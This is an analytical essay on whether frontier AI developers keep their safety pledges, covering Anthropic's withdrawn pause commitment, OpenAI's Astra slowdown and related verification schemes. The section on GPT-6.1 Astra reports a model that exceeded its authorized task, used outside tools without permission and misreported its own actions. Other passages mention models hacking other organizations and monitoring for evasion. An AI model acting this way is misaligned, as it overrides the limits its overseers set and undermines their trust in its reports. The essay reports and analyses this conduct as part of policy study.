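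Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a far better measure than training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than additional compute has. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. Outsiders are also poor at estimating compute, and their published estimates for Anthropic's models have usually been too high.

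A fixed compute limit would become looser as training methods improved. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every six months, then after a year a developer at the limit could train a model that would previously have needed four times as much. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a related concern about laws that assume more advanced AI will come from larger pretraining runs. Developers had begun to improve their models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

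Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than relying on loss alone. This covers more of the danger but gives companies more to argue about. If a developer is above the limit on one measure and below it on the other two, it can choose the reading that lets it continue, unless the agreement specifies in advance which measure counts.

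The two companies agree that developers should share measurements and that no single measure is enough. Both want progress to depend on whether people can still understand and control the models. But Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Pachocki told an interviewer in December that "we must establish a stopping point", but neither company has publicly named a number at which it would stop. Until they do, rivals can use their published curves to see how fast they are going, but not to check whether they are keeping a promise.

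### Checking the chips

Inspectors might instead monitor computing hardware. Satellite photographs and planning records show where large data centres are and roughly how much electricity they can use, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. OpenAI's figures from the summer also suggest that a developer can restrain its most dangerous model while using nearly as much computing power as before.

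In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that an inspector could later compare the snapshots with the training runs the developer had declared. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined six ways of verifying an international agreement on AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They thought the approaches were promising, but engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

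### Proof that helps the competition

The evidence that would best convince a rival may also help it catch up. If Anthropic showed OpenAI exactly why its research had sped up, OpenAI could copy the methods. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in November, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The objection is genuine, but a company that was breaking a promise would also raise it.

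Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they must confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one. Researchers have developed *information barriers*, devices that take detailed measurements but display only a yes or a no. Such a system could run a developer's model on a secret text and report only whether the model's loss was below an agreed limit. This would work for a clear rule about a date or a score, but not for METR's judgement about the speed of research, which requires weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence.

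Developers could also let the same evaluators into every company, to judge each by the same standard and tell its rivals only whether it had kept its commitment. Each developer would have to trust the evaluators not to pass its secrets to rivals and to be independent of those rivals. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and received an offer. METR disclosed this, the evaluator declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the evaluator's work.

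## What has become of the commitments AI companies have made?

Developers behave the same way whether or not they mean a promise, until keeping it requires a sacrifice. The record of AI companies' pledges is therefore informative mainly in cases where keeping one would have required giving something up.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

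In a game of Chicken, this is a promise to swerve. It prevents the crash and determines which developer gives way, which the payoff table does not. But it works only if the two companies agree on who is ahead and on whether the leader deserves help. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, so neither company was likely to concede that the other was safer.

The clause committing OpenAI to help a careful rival became harder to honour once the company had strong rivals and investors who had put billions of dollars into beating them. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, and Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles omit the promise. That month, Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so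 that nobody has the ring. On that view, helping a single rival to win would be a mistake, however careful the rival was. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which would have had to give up its business to keep the promise.

The charter itself survives. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI undertook that its restructured business would publish it.

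### What companies promised governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. None of the commitments required a company to withhold a model that it could test and report on.

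In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a rubric that broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

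A score of zero may mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security but did not disclose it. The scores are better evidence of whether outsiders could check the pledges than of whether companies kept them.

Companies found their promise to publish reports inconvenient when they were in a hurry. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. The delay was short, but people were already using the model before they could read about its risks.

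OpenAI made a more expensive promise of its own in July 2023. Over four years, it would give a new safety team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink as the company grew, falling below 7% if OpenAI's computing power tripled. In May 2024, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved it, with three years left to deliver the compute. Fortune reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

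At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the White House pledges. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

The first half of the commitment, publishing a safety framework, was easy to keep. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites a framework the company had published five months before the Seoul summit. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six. By March 2026, twelve companies had published such frameworks, counting Anthropic's original.

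The promise not to build a dangerous model is much harder to assess, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, and 21 months later it withdrew its own promise to pause.

### How Anthropic's promise worked

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. According to GovAI, the company later described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready.

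Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was rushing toward an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in the second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to act. This made the whole promise depend on what rivals did.

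In May 2025, Anthropic's commitment required major new safeguards for the first time. The company couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, so it put the third level's safeguards in place. It added *classifiers*, programs that watch a model's conversations and block dangerous advice. It also introduced more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, which would slow down anyone trying to steal the model's weights. The safeguards were ready when the model went on sale, so Anthropic didn't have to pause.

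Anthropic delivered most of what it had promised. Eight days before the release, however, it dropped one of the harder parts by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights.

The higher levels would have been far harder to meet. GovAI mentions a security standard meant to stop theft by hostile states, and Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, argued that no one can currently meet the level above that. Once a model could do all the work of Anthropic's most junior remote researchers, the old policy would also have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A company that can't build a required safeguard or make the required argument faces a pause with no obvious end.

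On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. It removed the language implying that it would pause on its own, and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped the threshold about junior researchers and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Instead of starting with strong safeguards that it might relax if rivals were careless, Anthropic would now start with weaker ones and strengthen them if rivals also strengthened theirs or if it had a clear lead. The two approaches might often have the same result if everyone knew exactly what rivals were doing, but when nobody knows, the new one leaves Anthropic free to continue.

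Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It technically didn't break its promise to pause, because it withdrew that promise before it was required to pause.

### Was Anthropic right to withdraw it?

Karnofsky defended the new policy at length. He is not a neutral judge, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but he had also spent years developing the idea he was now revising. He had always thought of the 2023 policy as a first attempt that might change radically. Voluntary commitments were supposed to prepare the way for regulation that would bind everyone, but political will for such regulation was much weaker than he had hoped, which left Anthropic facing the risks of pausing alone.

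He also thought the old policy gave the company's staff a reason to find that a model wasn't dangerous, because admitting that it was could force the company to halt. A policy that requires only an honest report removes much of that pressure. This is a strong argument against a tripwire when its owner decides whether it has been triggered, but a much weaker one when an outsider decides.

Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. Another argued that everyone had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the principle that it would stop if it couldn't make a model safe. This critic added that some people had chosen their careers partly because of that principle.

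Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he was surprised by how few examples he had seen that specified who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. Such examples would strengthen the critics' case, but their absence is only weak evidence that nobody relied on the promise. A recruit who turned down another job because of the promise may have no reason to say so publicly and no document to prove it.

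Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis but were giving their own views, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, while a report admitting that risks are too high, followed by a release, would have much less effect.

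They changed their minds after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise by pausing, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the exception in the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little danger even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last option, particularly since Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports that cover some models it uses only internally.

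Williams and Freund's conclusion is persuasive if the promise would have failed anyway. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and if its rivals thought so too, the promise wasn't restraining the rivals. But Anthropic could have tried to make the promise harder to escape, for example by letting an outside body decide whether a pause was due. It had little reason to do so once its leaders believed pausing alone would make the world less safe. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals.

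The only penalty Anthropic faced for withdrawing the promise was damage to its reputation, and such damage is hard to see in its sales or its November share offering. Both might have gone even better if Anthropic had kept the promise, but a rival watching them would not conclude that abandoning a safety pledge does serious harm to a company's business.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal safety group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

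On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days later, reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

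One of OpenAI's new rules is a small tripwire. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, though it still relies on people to stop the work.

The Hugging Face break-in is the most likely cause of OpenAI's first closures of training systems. They came on 20 July, after the break-in and more than two weeks before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, so the framework can't have required them on the basis of that finding. The closures also came before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that didn't slow down, though TechSpot pointed out that the August announcement came just over a week after his threat. The framework,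 an expensive rule that OpenAI had written beforehand, may have helped to extend the slowdown.

OpenAI was also preparing to replace the rule. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considered its framework, written largely in 2023, out of date for models that could hack on their own. Both OpenAI and Anthropic revised their policies as their models approached the dangerous levels, but Anthropic removed a requirement it could not practically meet alone, while OpenAI added requirements after an accident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the finding.

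### Four endorsements and an accord

On 12 September, the leaders of three rival companies responded to Amodei's essay on pacing, and Berkowitz quotes them. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

None of the companies named a speed, a date or a model they would delay, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking their commitments. OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within about two weeks. That is compatible with pacing if the company would otherwise have moved faster, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have.

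Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Staying private could reduce investor pressure to release models quickly. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Postponing a share offering is a smaller sacrifice for a company that can raise the money elsewhere.

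OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord's text fills one page. Its central principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

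*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. Developers should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outsider should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that laws might eventually make sense, but committed to following the measures regardless.

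The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its four layers requires a developer to hold back or slow down, and Deutscher notes that the companies were already doing several of the things in it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

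The accord may still be useful, because some of its terms are easy to check. Outsiders can find out whether a company has appointed an external auditor or set up a board committee. They will also sometimes learn that a model has broken into someone else's systems, because the victim may notice. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported such incidents in the months before they signed. If it happens again, people can point to a specific promise the company broke, which they can't do with a statement like "Dario is right."

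### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had used outside tools and services without asking permission.

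A public commitment arguably influenced OpenAI's decision to withhold a model. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on OpenAI's behalf that it would slow or stop any system it couldn't adequately safeguard. Nineteen days later, the company withheld a model that it expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. This was just before its annual developer conference, where it might have announced the model. Releasing the model after such a clear statement would have been embarrassing, and more so if the test results had leaked.

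But OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to do the same, and these could explain its decision without a commitment device. Customers who let a model operate their computers don't want it to exceed its instructions and then conceal what it did. OpenAI also already had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. After the Hugging Face break-in, another accident might have brought lawsuits or new laws.

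OpenAI had not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The thresholds in its framework cover dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, but the model failed tests of its behaviour. In August the company began requiring more evidence of good behaviour during training, and Lehane mentions a compulsory test before Astra models could be used more widely inside the company. Without a published passing score, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a standard it had already set or decided after seeing the results.

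OpenAI's earlier conduct also suggests that its leaders' judgement mattered more than its rules. Basu describes a New York Times report, published the day after OpenAI shelved the model, that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other organizations. Those warnings may have been less specific than the September test results. But the company's leaders made the final decision both times, and in between they had learned how damaging an accident could be.

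Suppose a company bound by its safety promises would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and one that only follows its own interests would do so 60% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that OpenAI is bound at 60%. The numbers are invented, but a modest change like this seems right. OpenAI would probably have shelved the model even without its September promise, though the promise may have made the decision easier. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

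Stronger evidence would come from a model that passed every commercial test and failed only a safety test whose passing score the company had published in advance.

### Which pledges held?

The table leaves out the September endorsements, which were too vague to keep or break, and the accord, which is too recent to judge.

| Pledge | Cost when it fell due | Could outsiders recognize a breach? | Result |
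|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI helps a safer rival that is ahead (2018) | Its place in the race | No | Never used; missing from its 2026 principles |
| Companies report on new models (2023) | Staff time and short delays | Yes | Mostly kept, sometimes late |
| OpenAI gives a fifth of its 2023 computing power to a safety team (2023) | A large share of a scarce resource | Only through leaks | Team dissolved within a year |
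| Companies publish safety frameworks (2024) | Staff time | Yes | Mostly kept, sometimes late |
| Anthropic builds stronger safeguards for more dangerous models (2023) | Months of engineering | Partly | Mostly kept, after a late change |
| Anthropic pauses if safeguards aren't ready (2023) | A halt of unknown length | Partly | Withdrawn before it fell due |
| OpenAI protects Critical models during development (2023) | Weeks of delay and extra computing power | Partly | Apparently kept, after an accident |

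Companies kept the four pledges that placed a limited burden on them and abandoned or neglected the three that threatened their position in the race. If burden had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three failed pledges were also the three most burdensome of the seven.

That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. Anyone who draws up such a list already knows how each pledge turned out and can easily, without meaning to, choose the examples or rank the costs to fit the pattern. OpenAI accounts for two of the three failures, so the pattern may partly reflect one company's habits. Companies also decide which acts of restraint to publicize. If a developer quietly broke a promise about its internal research, the broken promise would not appear in the table.

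The two pledges that outsiders could check most easily, to publish reports and frameworks, were also the least burdensome, so it is unclear from the record whether companies kept them because someone was watching or because they were easy to keep. A burdensome promise that outsiders could easily check would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is neither burdensome nor easy for outsiders to check.

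All seven pledges also lacked a serious penalty for breaking them. Their mixed record is a good reason to doubt a developer that offers only a promise, but we can't infer from it how the same companies would behave if breaking a promise cost them several billion dollars.
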